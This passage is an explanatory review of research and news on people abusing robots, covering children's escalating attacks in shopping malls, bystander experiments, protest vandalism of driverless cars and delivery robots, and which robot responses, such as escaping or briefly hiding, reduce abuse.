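A humanlike robot's gender also matters. In the YouTube comments that Strait, Aguillon and colleagues analysed, a humanlike appearance was associated with far more objectification, but only for female robots. Designing a robot to look like a woman may therefore give some people a new way to abuse it.

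### Why onlookers' sympathy is a poor guide

Much of the evidence that human-likeness protects robots comes from people watching videos. Yang and colleagues found that viewers were angrier when the abused robot was two-legged (average rating 4.2) or humanoid (4.1) than when it was spider-like (3.0). Viewers' faces showed the most anger when the two-legged robot was abused, though they also found that robot the creepiest. When the robot was more human-like, viewers were more inclined to condemn the abuser's character than to worry about damaged property.

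People in the videos attacked each robot in a different way, so the viewers could have been reacting partly to the kind of attack. Kicking a robot until it falls over may look worse than breaking off a leg, whatever the robot looks like.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their findings could guide the design of robots for places where people may mistreat them. The findings could help if the aim is to get bystanders to object, but they don't show that a human-like robot would make the abuser stop.

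Kuster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, studied how 160 people responded to videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba vacuum. Their results suggest that a robot's human-like abilities may do more than its appearance to make viewers think it has a mind, while its appearance may attract more compassion. Designers could use this to win the public's sympathy. But a robot with surprising abilities might also interest people who want to see what happens when they push it over.

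People's moral judgements can differ sharply from their conduct. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 video clips of violence and abuse against either a human or a robot. They found no significant difference between the two in how moral people thought the actions were. Yet participants in Bartneck's earlier shock experiment went further with a robot than Milgram's had with a human.

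Evidence about empathy has the same weakness. *Verbal Disinhibition* cites research in which people empathised more with robots that looked more human, but also several studies in which a robot's pleas for sympathy generally failed to move people. A designer relying on the first finding might build a robot that looks human and begs for mercy, but the begging could have rewarded the children in the mall who wanted to see a reaction. A sympathetic adult might have stepped in, but the abuse happened mostly when no adults were nearby.

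## How does one person's prodding become a group attack?

Children who kick or punch a robot usually escalate to it in small steps, and they are more likely to take each step if other children are present or already abusing the robot. The other children probably contribute to the escalation, but researchers haven't proved that they cause it. Bystanders can also restrain abuse. In laboratory experiments, most adults who watched a stranger mistreat a small robot helped it in some way, though many were reluctant to confront the stranger.

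### Four stages and five influences

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) studied nine children who had seriously abused a robot, following each child's behaviour from the first encounter until the child left. Their method, the Trajectory Equifinality Model, compares the routes by which people reach the same outcome. They used the nine routes to build a model with four stages: approach, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse.

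They also looked for events that pushed a child into each stage and identified five, which they call "social guides". All five involve other people.

| Stage | Influence on the child |
|---|---|
| Approach | Other children are present |
| Mild abuse | Another child is mildly abusing the robot |
| Physical abuse | Another child is physically abusing the robot |
| Severe abuse | Another child acts jointly with them |
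| Severe abuse | Other people encourage them |

Imagine a seven-year-old called Sota walking through a shopping mall. He sees three children standing around a robot and goes over to look. One of them keeps stepping in front of it to make it stop, so Sota tries that too. A few minutes later a boy shoves the robot and doesn't get into trouble, and Sota pushes it. Then the two boys start pushing it together. Somebody's older brother laughs and tells them to push harder, and Sota kicks it.

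Sota ended up attacking a robot without setting out to, each time doing something only slightly worse than what he had just done or seen. In a 2022 talk whose title translates as "The escalation model of robot bullying", Yamada said that serious robot abuse develops little by little, as bullying between people does.

The model doesn't explain why the first child started, but curiosity could. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) note in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* that people at the South Korean demonstration often began by blocking the robots' sensors or hitting their bumpers to trigger a response, and went on to abuse them.

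The two influences on severe abuse closely match two roles that psychologists have described in bullying between people. Tan and colleagues explain that a bully may have "assistants", who join in, and "reinforcers", who encourage the bully or provide an audience. Bullying can also involve "defenders", who take the victim's side, and "outsiders", who do nothing.

### Do children really push each other on?

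Like the mall interviews, the nine cases included only children who had abused the robot, so Yamada, Kanda and Tomita tested the model on much larger groups.

For the first three influences, they analysed 12 hours of data covering 522 children who entered the area they were observing. They recorded what each child did and whether the relevant influence was present. For the last two, they analysed 40 hours of data that included 363 children who had physically abused the robot, and looked at which of them went on to do something more serious. All five influences correlated with the behaviour the model predicted.

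A correlation could arise even if the children had no effect on each other. Friends tend to be alike, so two boisterous boys who arrive together might both shove the robot when either might have done it alone. The lack of adults nearby, which was typical of the abuse in the Osaka mall, could also lead several children to misbehave at about the same time without copying anybody.

The length of a child's visit could matter too. A child who stays longer is likely to see more abuse and has more chances to commit it.

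Encouragement might result from the abuse. A child who kicks a robot attracts attention, and friends may start cheering because the kicking is already exciting. Joint attacks are similarly hard to interpret. When two children attack a robot together, each has a partner, but one may have led while the other followed.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly choosing which children see someone push the robot. But that would mean showing some children how to bully it, which few parents would agree to.

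Other studies make it more plausible that children influence one another. *Serious Play to Encourage Socialization between Unfamiliar Children* (2025) describes children playing with Robert Robot, which asked them to put LEGO bricks in its toy box. The children copied how others played, and older children often demonstrated the robot to younger ones. Then they sought praise, and onlookers often cheered and applauded. The play often became competitive, with children showing off by repeatedly throwing bricks into the box as if playing basketball.

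The children playing with Robert Robot copied each other, received encouragement and became more physical, but they didn't abuse it. These influences may be normal when a group of children plays with an unfamiliar machine.

Adults also approach robots after seeing others do so. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot that approached passers-by in a city for help when it was uncertain. One person went over after watching a group interact with it, and two groups that had hesitated at first later engaged with it together. Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Help a Delivery Robot?*, propose using this influence deliberately, by letting people see others help delivery robots so that helping comes to seem normal.

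### Copying the abuser or helping the robot

Video experiments provide more direct evidence that watching abuse changes people's attitudes. In *Witnessing robot mistreatment*, Gong (2025) showed participants videos of a customer either mistreating a service robot or behaving neutrally toward it.

In the first experiment, with 200 participants, the mistreatment had two opposing effects. It made rudeness towards the robot seem more acceptable, which made participants more inclined to be rude. It also made the robot seem more like a victim, and participants who saw it that way felt more empathy and were more inclined to be considerate.

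The second experiment, with 320 participants, also varied how human-like the robot was. Participants felt more empathy for a more human-like robot and had less intention of being rude to it. Those with a stronger "moral identity", meaning that being a moral person mattered more to how they saw themselves, were less likely to pick up the bad behaviour.

According to Gong, people copy the mistreatment because they learn from other customers what they can get away with. Mistreating a robot "can implicitly signal what is acceptable within that environment", Gong told Willing (2025), in *Customer Reactions to Robot Mistreatment Could Redefine Service Culture*. Sota learned the same thing when he saw another boy shove the robot without getting into trouble.

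The experiments give better evidence about causes than observations of children can, because Gong controlled what people saw. But they measured only what participants said they intended to do after watching a video. Someone who feels slightly more inclined to be rude might never act on it, especially in front of other customers. Gong also measured beliefs about what was permissible rather than changing them directly, so it's less certain that those beliefs produced the intentions.

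### What bystanders do when the abuse is in front of them

*Can Robots Be Bullied?* (Sanoubari, Young and colleagues, 2021) found that people say they would be less willing to step in for a bullied robot than for a bullied human. Tan and colleagues tested what people do when they see someone bully a robot.

The researchers invited 48 adults, one at a time, to a small conference room at an American university, supposedly to try out games with a robot. The robot, Cozmo, was a small mobile toy that could express emotions through sounds and movements. A second participant, a 24-year-old man, was secretly working for them.

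The two people had to memorise Braille letters. The experimenter left the room so that her authority wouldn't affect the participant's behaviour. The man kept making mistakes on purpose and abusing the robot for them. At first he only insulted it, for example by calling it a "stupid toy". Later he lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and finally knocked it over.

The researchers varied two aspects of the robot's behaviour. For half the participants, it showed what the researchers called empathy, acting happy or sad depending on how well people did in the memory test. For the other half, it was indifferent to the results. It also responded to abuse in one of three ways: it ignored the abuse, looked sad and then shut down for 15 seconds, or stayed active and acted sad, then later angry. This gave six versions of the experiment, with eight participants in each.

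Most people helped in some way:

- 45 of the 48 (94%) set the robot upright after the man knocked it over. Of these, 38 did so in front of him, after about seven seconds on average, and the other seven waited until he had left the room.
- 27 (56%) said something to discourage the abuse, such as asking him why he was angry.
- 16 (33%) moved the robot during the task, which the researchers interpreted partly as an attempt to get it away from him.

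But nobody explicitly told him to stop. The closest anyone came was "You probably shouldn't do that."

The 94% figure overstates people's bravery, since picking up a fallen robot takes little courage. Some participants did it for practical reasons, because they wanted the robot to work properly or were afraid it would break. Others said that they felt sorry for it or that the man's behaviour wasn't right. Nineteen people who had set the robot upright said afterwards that they hadn't intervened.

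By comparison, Tan and colleagues cite research in which other children spontaneously intervened in 20% to 25% of bullying episodes. Standing up to a bully is a much bigger step than picking up a toy, so these figures don't show that robots get more protection than children do.

Participants who said they hadn't intervened often felt it wasn't their place to tell somebody how to treat an object, or didn't want to correct a stranger. One feared "being judged for caring about the robot". Another assumed someone else would be watching. This assumption resembles the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when they think others could. The experiment may have weakened this effect, because the participant was the only other person in the room.

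### Does the robot's reaction bring people to its defence?

It's less clear that the robot's behaviour affected how much people helped. Of those who saw the empathetic robot, 71% said they had intervened, compared with 42% of those who saw the indifferent one. In the videos, however, half of the participants with the indifferent robot moved it, compared with one in six of those with the empathetic robot. Tan and colleagues suggest that people felt freer to move a robot that wasn't contributing to the task. Participants may also have been more likely to count setting the empathetic robot upright as an intervention, because it had to be upright to do its job.

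People felt worse about the abuse when the robot shut down. They rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.6 out of 7, compared with about 5.1 when the robot acted sad and angry or did nothing. They were also more distressed than people who saw the sad and angry robot. Tan and colleagues concluded that shutting down seemed the most effective way to motivate people to help. But participants who saw the shutdown weren't significantly more likely to intervene, so the conclusion is based on how they felt.

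The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Each version had eight participants, and almost everyone set the robot upright, so one of the robot's responses could not have done much better than another. The researchers suggest that anger might even have discouraged help by making the robot seem able to defend itself. Some participants found its angry noises annoying.

In *Prompting Prosocial Human Interventions in Response to Robot Mistreatment*, Connolly, Mocz and colleagues (2020) tried using other robots as bystanders. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes how a participant, a researcher posing as another participant and three Cozmos built structures out of wooden blocks. One robot, marked in yellow, kept making mistakes. The researcher called it stupid, pushed its head down, shook it and threw it across the table. Each time, the yellow robot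 looked sad and shut down for ten seconds.

The other two robots ignored the abuse in front of some participants, and in front of the rest they turned towards the yellow robot and acted sad. Participants were more likely to intervene when the other robots acted sad. The researchers counted strong interventions, such as blocking the abuse or telling the abuser to stop, and weak ones, such as checking on the robot afterwards. Yale Daily News reports that some people stepped in just before the abuse happened, and some changed how the group did the task so that the robot would avoid more trouble.

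IEEE Spectrum reports 13 explanations from participants who didn't intervene, nine from people whose bystander robots had ignored the abuse and four from people whose robots had acted sad. Five were about feeling shy, scared or uncomfortable with confronting the abuser. The other eight were that the robot had no feelings or wouldn't break, or that intervening might affect the task.

The sad robots didn't increase participants' reported empathy for the victim or make the treatment seem more abusive. Connolly and colleagues think people may have felt empathy without noticing it, or may have come to see the abuser as an outsider in the group. It's also possible that the robots that did nothing made doing nothing seem normal, and so discouraged people from helping.

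When the other robots acted sad, the researcher pointed out that they "looked sad for him". Another possible, simpler explanation is that this remark prompted people to object, whatever the robots did. The researchers could test this by repeating the experiment without the remark.

Neither experiment shows that bystanders can stop a real abuser, because the abuser was following a script and was supposed to keep going regardless of what the participant did. However, Tan and colleagues cite a study of elementary school pupils in which intervention by other children stopped more than half of the bullying situations.

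Even a sympathetic bystander may lose patience with a robot. In a trial run of the experiment with three robots, the yellow robot accidentally destroyed something the two people had built. Marynel Vázquez, who led the research, told IEEE Spectrum that one participant mildly mistreated a robot too after watching the abuse. The researchers then made the robot's mistakes less serious.

### Why it matters who is watching

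The adults in these experiments mostly helped the robot, while the children around robots in public often joined in the abuse. Age may explain part of the difference, but the situations were also very different. Each adult was alone with a stranger and had no friendship to protect by going along with him. A child in a group may be among friends, and defending the robot would spoil their fun.

Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that both laboratory studies involved only two people and small robots, so we don't know how well the methods would work in public. A passer-by might gladly pick up a toy that fell over on a table, but hesitate to approach a group of teenagers kicking a delivery robot.

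Children have also restrained each other from abusing a tortoise-shaped robot, so bystanders don't always make abuse worse. Chatbots can have an audience too, and people in online crowds have sometimes encouraged each other to provoke one.

### Stopping the first child

Once many children are abusing a robot, they are very difficult to stop. Nishiwaki and colleagues attribute this observation to Yamada's team, who recommended preventing the first abusive act by a single child. The model helps explain why that should be easier. A child who blocks a robot alone has nobody to copy and no partner or audience. Stopping that child also means the next one to arrive won't see anyone abusing the robot. If an adult persuades one child in a group of five to stop, the other four are still setting an example.

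Bystanders, too, should find it easier to step in early. Some adults in the laboratory were too uncomfortable to confront one stranger, and a group would presumably be more intimidating. If Gong is right about permissibility, even a mild objection could help by showing everyone nearby that the behaviour isn't acceptable.

Nobody seems to have tested this by trying the same intervention on lone children and on groups. Groups that have started kicking a robot may contain the most determined children, who would have been hard to stop at any point.

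Intervening early also means dealing with many children who would never have gone further. Scolding every child who steps in front of a robot once would make the robot unpleasant to be around. It would make more sense to step in after a child has blocked the robot repeatedly but before anyone else joins. Nishiwaki and colleagues similarly designed a robot that acted angrier the longer a single child obstructed it.

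## When is damaging a robot a protest?

Damaging a robot is a protest when the person does it to object to something, such as the robot's job or the company that owns it. Few attacks are easy to classify, because most attackers leave without explaining themselves. The clearest recent protester is Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor in Philadelphia, but she stood in the robots' way and didn't damage them.

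### Malicious and political vandalism

*Robot Vandalism* (2026), a paper from a conference on human–robot interaction, argues that researchers in the field mostly treat attacks on robots as senseless or immoral, and so look for remedies in better design or public education. The paper uses sociological theories of vandalism to argue that some attacks are ideological or political rather than "malicious", meaning that people use them to express a view or pursue an aim in a wider struggle.

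The criminologist Stanley Cohen drew a similar distinction in 1973, when he classified vandalism by the offender's purpose. *Defacing the map* (2014) lists Cohen's five types:

- *Acquisitive* vandalism is theft or looting.
- *Tactical or ideological* vandalism draws attention to a social or political issue.
- *Vindictive* vandalism is revenge on somebody.
- *Play* vandalism is damage that children cause by accident during games.
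- *Malicious* vandalism is a violent outpouring of rage.

A later researcher, Sutton, added a category for vandalism meant to gain status among peers. These categories overlap, since a protester can also be furious or want to impress friends.

Theories of vandalism also suggest why a robot might become a political target. *Defacing the map* describes Fisher and Baron's 1982 account, in which people who feel unfairly treated damage public property because they see it as a symbol of an unfair system. A company's robot on a public pavement would be an obvious symbol. But other criminologists have criticised theories like this as inadequate.

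*Robot Vandalism* examines three attacks in the context of their cities and the surrounding public debate. This approach can show what an attack came to mean to people, but it provides weaker evidence about what the attackers were thinking, because someone can smash a robot during a political dispute just for fun.

### Waymo, K5 and hitchBOT

In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people damaged at least six Waymo self-driving taxis and set some of them on fire (Mathews, 2025, *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*). The protests were obviously political, but it's less clear why people attacked the taxis.

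The New Republic's *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis* argues that it was "no accident" that the burned cars were driverless. One possible motive is opposition to surveillance, because the cars carry cameras. Time quotes a critic who fears that such technology is making it harder for people to avoid being watched, and Waymo's statement that it "carefully" checks that every police request is lawful. But eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* reports that Waymo had "no reason to believe" anyone had specifically targeted its cars, some of which had been dropping off passengers nearby.

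People may also burn a driverless taxi for reasons unrelated to robots. It may have nobody inside, and it belongs to a large company, so no neighbour loses a car. If the crowd spared other companies' vehicles on the same streets, the protesters probably had something against Waymo or driverless cars in particular.

People had attacked Waymo cars before these protests. eWeek reports that in January 2025 a group in Los Angeles smashed the windows of an empty one and tore off its doors. *Waymos’ lack of humanity may help rationalize violence, Co-Director says* (Tech Policy Lab, 2025) gives a less political explanation. Ryan Calo, a co-director of the lab, thinks the cars are easier to attack because they don't look like people, and that they are "more thrilling to vandalize than a mailbox".

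The 2017 attack on the Knightscope K5, a guard robot that monitored homeless people in San Francisco, fits the political explanation better. Anyone who objected to its job had a reason to attack this particular robot. Smearing it with faeces seems meant more to show contempt than to stop it working. However, Popular Science identifies the attackers only as local residents. If they were homeless people the robot had monitored, they had a direct interest in getting rid of it. Other residents might have acted out of solidarity or for fun.

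HitchBOT is the weakest evidence for the political explanation. Nobody knows why someone destroyed the hitchhiking robot in Philadelphia in 2015. It wasn't guarding anything or doing anyone's job. The attacker could have seen it as a symbol of technology in general, but that is true of almost any robot. The paper claims only that some attacks are political, so its argument doesn't depend on hitchBOT.

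HitchBOT is also a problem for Calo's explanation. Calo couldn't imagine people doing the same to "something that felt more like a person", but someone cut off hitchBOT's head.

### The attacks on delivery robots in 2026

Several recent attacks on delivery robots could be protest, play or both. The Business Times reports that a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves knocking a robot over and slamming it onto the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI," got nearly 2.5 million views on social media.

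The men gave a political reason in the caption, but they may have meant it as a joke. Adding a slogan to a video is easy, and a good one attracts viewers. Sutton's idea of vandalism for status fits the video at least as well as protest does. Even so, the men presumably expected viewers to enjoy the idea of fighting back against AI, so the caption may be better evidence of public feeling than of their own motives.

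Other attacks don't seem political. The Business Times describes an unsteady pedestrian in Los Angeles who kicked a robot, crouched to look into its LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. In Philadelphia, someone toppled an Uber Eats robot late at night, around when a trolley full of people singing karaoke went by. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) called it "hitchBOT all over again" and reported that it was the second such incident in two weeks.

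The newspaper wrote that people had "hazed" the robot, which makes the attack sound like a prank, but a different headline could have made it sound like a revolt. *Rage against robots* (Oravec, 2022) examines how the media present attacks on robots and the motives behind them. When the attackers don't explain themselves, the public may know only the motive a journalist suggested.

Operators tend to treat the attacks as crimes. *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* (Wilkins) quotes the response "We take this sort of criminal damage very seriously." This is reasonable, since a broken robot costs the same to repair whatever the attacker's politics. But to prevent further attacks, operators need to know why people damage the robots.

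Some people object to the robots without touching them. In *Are Delivery Robots Scanning You Into a Database Scarier Than Flock?*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on two lawsuits in which Chicago residents allege that delivery robots recorded them and stored their data without consent.

### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

Marvin has repeatedly explained her motive in public. Uber Eats robots arrived in Philadelphia in March 2026, and she had been blocking them for months, delaying each one for a few minutes, according to Sottile.

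On 14 October, Marvin was leaving a flu shot appointment when she saw a robot and blocked it. PhillyVoice reports that she had been there for "quite a long time" when police officers asked her to step aside and let it finish its delivery. She repeatedly refused, and they arrested her. She said she was protesting "corporations that displace human delivery workers" to make more money.

The police charged Marvin with one count of disorderly conduct. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she plans to contest the charge in court. She argues that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives her the right to demonstrate on a public pavement. When a reporter asked whether she planned to continue, she replied, "I do. Why not?" No outcome seems to have been reported yet.

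Knutsson (2026) points out in *Pennsylvania law requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians* that state law requires the robot to give way. The police nevertheless told a pedestrian to give way. Marvin may still lose, because a law that protects people walking past a robot may not entitle them to block it indefinitely.

People often give way to robots without police involvement. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) observed delivery robots in two districts of Seoul for more than 120 hours and found that pedestrians routinely yielded to them. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege". Someone who resents having to step aside may object to every robot on the pavement, even if it asks politely.

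Their study also complicates Marvin's claim about jobs. The Seoul robots looked autonomous, but human operators followed them, often hiding nearby while customers collected their orders. Shop staff also had extra work. One café owner explained that human riders came in to pick up orders, but staff had to carry the robots' orders outside and load them. Cheon and Shin conclude that delivery robots rearrange human labour instead of replacing it. That may not be true in Philadelphia, and a courier who loses work gains nothing if a robot company hires somebody else. Marvin could still be protesting even if the claim about jobs is wrong.

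### How to tell protest from play

Four questions help tell a protest from play: does the person give a reason, does the target fit that reason, who is watching, and would the person damage the robot alone?

| Case | Stated reason | Does the target fit a grievance? | Company or audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin | Loss of couriers' jobs | Yes | Began alone, then drew a small crowd |
| K5 | None known | Yes, it monitored homeless people | Unknown |
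| Waymo cars in Los Angeles | Mostly suggested by commentators | Disputed | A large protest |
| Sacramento video | A caption, possibly a joke | Plausibly | Three men and millions of viewers |
| HitchBOT | None known | No obvious grievance | Unknown |

A stated reason is more convincing if the person has suffered for it. Marvin gave her reason to several reporters and accepted arrest, while the men in Sacramento gained an audience.

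The choice of target can suggest a motive even when nobody gives a reason. Someone worried about couriers' jobs is likely to block delivery robots and leave a hitchhiking robot alone, whereas someone who wants to tip over a robot will probably pick the easiest one. *Violence against robots* distinguishes between attacking a robot as an organisation's property and attacking it as if it were an individual. Most protest is aimed at the organisation, but the man who crouched down to tell a robot "You suck" seems to have been addressing it as an individual.

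An audience is poor evidence of whether someone damaging a robot is protesting, because protesters and show-offs both want attention. Acting alone is more informative. Marvin, for example, had no friends with her to impress when she stopped a robot on her way out of a medical appointment. But people who attack in a group may still have a political motive. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed automation in the 19th century, wrecked machines in organised raids.

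Some attacks probably have mixed motives. The New York Sun's *Vandals Target Self-Driving Taxis, Tag Them With Graffiti* describes masked people who cornered a Waymo car in San Francisco and filmed themselves covering it with graffiti while passengers sat inside. Police received reports of three attacks on driverless cars in the same district that evening. The vandals might have hated the cars, enjoyed the attention, or both. Knowing whether they would have done it without a camera wouldn't settle this, because a protester might also see no point in acting if nobody would find out.

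It may be more useful to ask what would satisfy the person. If Uber Eats went back to using human couriers, Marvin would presumably stop blocking its deliveries. It's hard to think of any concession that would have satisfied the three men in Sacramento, who seem to have thrown the robot for fun.

### Why a friendlier robot won't satisfy a protester

Designers often assume that someone who attacks a robot is upset with it. In *Reaction to vandalism*, Layer and Pollmann offer design guidance for cases where a user kicks or hits a robot "out of frustration or anger". They advise that the robot should react immediately and protect itself if the attacks are repeated or forceful. This could work well if the robot has just failed at a task. But Marvin wasn't angry about anything the robot had done to her, so an apology from it would be irrelevant.

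The same applies to making a robot more likeable. Billy Penn (2026) reports that Avride gave the Uber Eats robots eyes with different expressions. Lindsay Ouellette, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on robot abuse at Temple University, told the outlet that humanising robots "doesn't actually act as a protective factor". According to Byrne, an artist in Philadelphia has built a pink, potato-like robot as a friendlier alternative to the robots people kick. A more likeable delivery robot might discourage some pranksters, but it would give Marvin more to worry about, because customers might prefer it to a courier.

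Some responses to an attack could strengthen a protester's objection. A robot that warns an attacker "I am recording you" might frighten off a drunk, but would confirm the fears of somebody protesting against surveillance. Calling the police can clear the pavement, but Marvin's arrest also brought her protest national news coverage.

The people who decide where robots go and what they do can address a protester's complaint. A company could limit the number of robots on a street, delete its recordings promptly or guarantee work for its couriers, and a city could ask residents before allowing robots. These measures would do little about children who kick robots out of curiosity or for fun, so an operator that mistakes those children for protesters could change its policies without stopping the abuse.

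Robots still have to protect themselves, because a kick meant as a protest does as much damage as any other. Turning round and leaving might be a sensible response to someone like Marvin, since it would end the confrontation without a fight. She would have won that encounter, but the company would have lost only one delivery.

### Do people protest against chat assistants?

It's unclear how many people are hostile to chat assistants for political reasons. People worry about AI taking jobs and collecting data, but they don't necessarily abuse assistants because of it. Chat logs are a poor way to find out, because a message such as "you're useless and you're stealing people's jobs" could come from a committed opponent of AI or from someone frustrated that a spreadsheet formula didn't work.

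Protest may also be less common in chat than on the street. Marvin had to share the pavement with robots, but someone who objects to a chat assistant can often refuse to use it. People who refuse leave no messages, so the most determined opponents may be missing from the logs. A private insult is also a poor form of protest because it usually has no audience and doesn't disrupt anyone else's use.

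The comparison with delivery robots works better where people can't avoid the assistant, such as when an employer requires staff to use one or a company replaces its telephone helpline with a chatbot. A customer who swears at that chatbot could be protesting against the loss of human staff, or could just be frustrated that it hasn't solved their problem. If the chatbot then solves the problem, the frustrated customer should calm down, but the protester will still object to the loss of staff.

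## Which robot responses stop abuse, and which feed it?

Robots have had some success against abuse by leaving before it starts, pausing a game that children want to continue, or acting furious. Polite requests and orders to stop have both mostly failed. Nobody seems to have compared all these responses in one place. The ones that worked also have drawbacks, because a robot that leaves stops doing its job and one that acts furious frightens children.

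| Response | Setting | Result | Cost to the robot's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or order | Osaka mall; New Zealand campus | Wording made little difference in the mall; most offenders on campus carried on | Almost none |
| Warning sound | Field test of a South Korean service robot | Didn't reduce abuse effectively | Almost none |
| Appeal to pity | Anecdotes about an early social robot | Tended to make matters worse | Almost none |
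| Escape | Osaka mall | Fewer cases of abuse | The robot interrupts its work |
| Suspended interaction | Field tests of a tortoise-shaped robot | Hiding for 14 seconds reduced abuse, but 7 seconds increased it | Nobody can play while it hides |
| Furious anger | Japanese laboratory, 23 children | Average obstructions of 2.91, against 4.65 for a calm robot | Little, but it scares children |

### Asking people to stop

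In the Osaka mall, Dražen Brščić and colleagues (2015) had the robot try stronger and more emotional wording as well as polite requests. According to Nishiwaki and colleagues, none of these seemed to work well. Brščić and Takayuki Kanda worked on both studies, so the two were summarising their own results.

Asking may not stop the abuse because a request mainly gives people information, and a child who is blocking a robot on purpose already knows they are in its way. Someone who has stopped in front of it to check their phone may not have noticed it, and will probably move when it speaks. It still makes sense for a robot to ask first, because anyone who stays put after a clear request is more likely to be blocking it deliberately.

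Firm orders did little better on the university campus in *Too good to be true*, where most of the people who touched the robot or stole its cookies laughed and carried on. The robot, a 58-centimetre Nao standing on a table, could not enforce its orders. The researchers suggest that its protests may have rewarded people by being funny. They also suggest that its submissiveness, height and novelty may explain why people abused it but not the human who took its place.

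The study had no silent robot for comparison, so it can't show that speaking made people press the power button more often. The people who heard the robot's orders were also unlikely to obey, since they had already touched it or stolen from it. Another 388 people noticed the robot and kept walking without hearing the orders.

### Warnings and appeals to pity

Naver Labs, a South Korean technology company, had a mobile service robot called AROUND play warning sounds when it detected abuse. Jason J. Choi of Naver Labs says in IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing* that the sounds did not effectively reduce abuse. He thinks reactions like these make children more curious and motivate them to continue.

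Another possible problem is that nothing unpleasant followed AROUND's warnings, since Choi doesn't mention any consequence. If there was none, children who discovered this would have treated the sound as just a noise they could make the robot produce.

The evidence against appealing to pity is mostly anecdotal. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite Scheeff and colleagues, whose social robot sometimes attracted aggression from boys. The robot's angry expressions reduced the aggression, while its other emotional expressions tended to make it worse.

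The interviews that Nishiwaki and colleagues held after their own experiment suggest why pity is unreliable. Of the 23 children, 15 said that at least some of the robots had looked troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them. Even feeling sorry wasn't always enough to stop a child. One said, "I felt sorry for [the robot], but I give priority to curiosity." Two others didn't feel sorry at all. Looking sad may work better on bystanders, who sometimes defend a robot.

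### Running away

Brščić and colleagues had more success when the robot left before the abuse started. They built a statistical model of when children abused it and combined this with a computer simulation of pedestrians. As IEEE Spectrum explains, the robot estimated the probability of abuse from three things:

- how long the interaction had lasted
- how crowded the area was
- whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, a rough way to tell adults from children.

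If the probability was too high, the robot headed for a more crowded area or a taller person.

Suppose two eight-year-olds have been standing in front of the robot for a minute in an otherwise empty corridor. Because they are short, have stayed for a while and have no adults nearby, the robot heads for a shop entrance where several adults are talking. If their mother had been with them, the robot would presumably have rated the risk lower and might have stayed.

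People in the mall abused the robot less when it used this method. It isn't clear which part of the escape reduced the abuse. Leaving ends the encounter, but the adults the robot moves toward may also deter children or step in.

Choi, by contrast, lists escaping among the responses that don't work, because it excites children's curiosity. Both claims could be true if timing matters. The mall robot originally turned around when someone blocked it, which let children steer it. A robot that leaves before the teasing begins gives them less to play with, though they could still chase it.

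The main drawback of escaping is that the robot has to stop working while it does so. Nishiwaki and colleagues point out that children can therefore still disrupt its work. They could keep a patrol robot out of a corridor just by gathering there, and a delivery robot would arrive late.

The height rule also assumes that children threaten the robot and adults protect it. A typical ten-year-old is about 1.4 metres tall, so the robot would treat most teenagers as adults. It might also mistake someone in a wheelchair for a child. Running towards tall people would not have protected the delivery robot that three men slammed onto the pavement in Sacramento.

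### Suspending the game

Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing Behaviors*, tried making a robot stop playing when children abused it. Shelly is a tortoise-like robot big enough for five to seven children to play with at once. Its shell lights up and senses touches and blows, and its head and four limbs wiggle. When a child hits, kicks or lifts it, Shelly turns off its lights, pulls its head and limbs into the shell and keeps them there for a while. The team intended it for places such as amusement parks and kindergartens (*Shelly, a Tortoise-Like Robot for One-to-Many Interaction with Children*, 2018).

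The length of the pause turned out to matter a great deal, IEEE Spectrum reports:

- With 14 seconds of hiding, children abused Shelly significantly less than when it didn't hide at all.
- With 7 seconds, abuse increased, because children treated the hiding itself as a reward.
- With 28 seconds, they got bored and left.

A child who hits Shelly gets to see its head and legs disappear, but then has to wait before playing again. The disappearance looks much the same however long the wait is. Seeing it again may be worth a seven-second wait, but when the wait was 14 seconds, the children seem to have preferred to keep playing.

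It would help to know what the researchers compared the 7-second version with. IEEE Spectrum describes the increase in abuse as a change from the 14-second version, so short hiding may only have been less effective than longer hiding. If children hit Shelly more when it hid for 7 seconds than when it never hid, that would be much stronger evidence that hiding rewarded them.

Whether 28 seconds is too long depends on the robot's job. Shelly is meant to entertain children, so driving them away defeats its purpose. A delivery robot's operator would want children to get bored and leave, but the robot shouldn't stand still for 28 seconds, because a child who blocks its path is trying to stop it.

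Choi suggests suspending only the friendly part of a robot's behaviour. AROUND, for example, could greet people warmly and stop greeting them when it detected abuse. This would let the robot keep working, but would discourage only children who cared about being greeted. Nishiwaki and colleagues similarly mention research suggesting that "love-withdrawal", in which a parent disciplines a child by withholding affection, could help counter robot abuse.

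The evidence from Shelly is limited. Ku and colleagues published the result in a two-page report, and they had told children beforehand that Shelly would get scared and hide if abused. Some children may have behaved better because an adult had explained the rule. In a shopping mall, nobody would explain it, and children would have to work out why the robot had stopped.

Other children helped enforce the rule. Choi told IEEE Spectrum that when one child's hitting made Shelly hide, others who wanted to keep playing often complained until the child stopped. Some children who had met Shelly before told newcomers to pet it and not hit it. But Choi also saw children join in when somebody started hitting the shell, apparently because they enjoyed doing it together. Hiding does not penalize a group that would rather hit Shelly than play with it.

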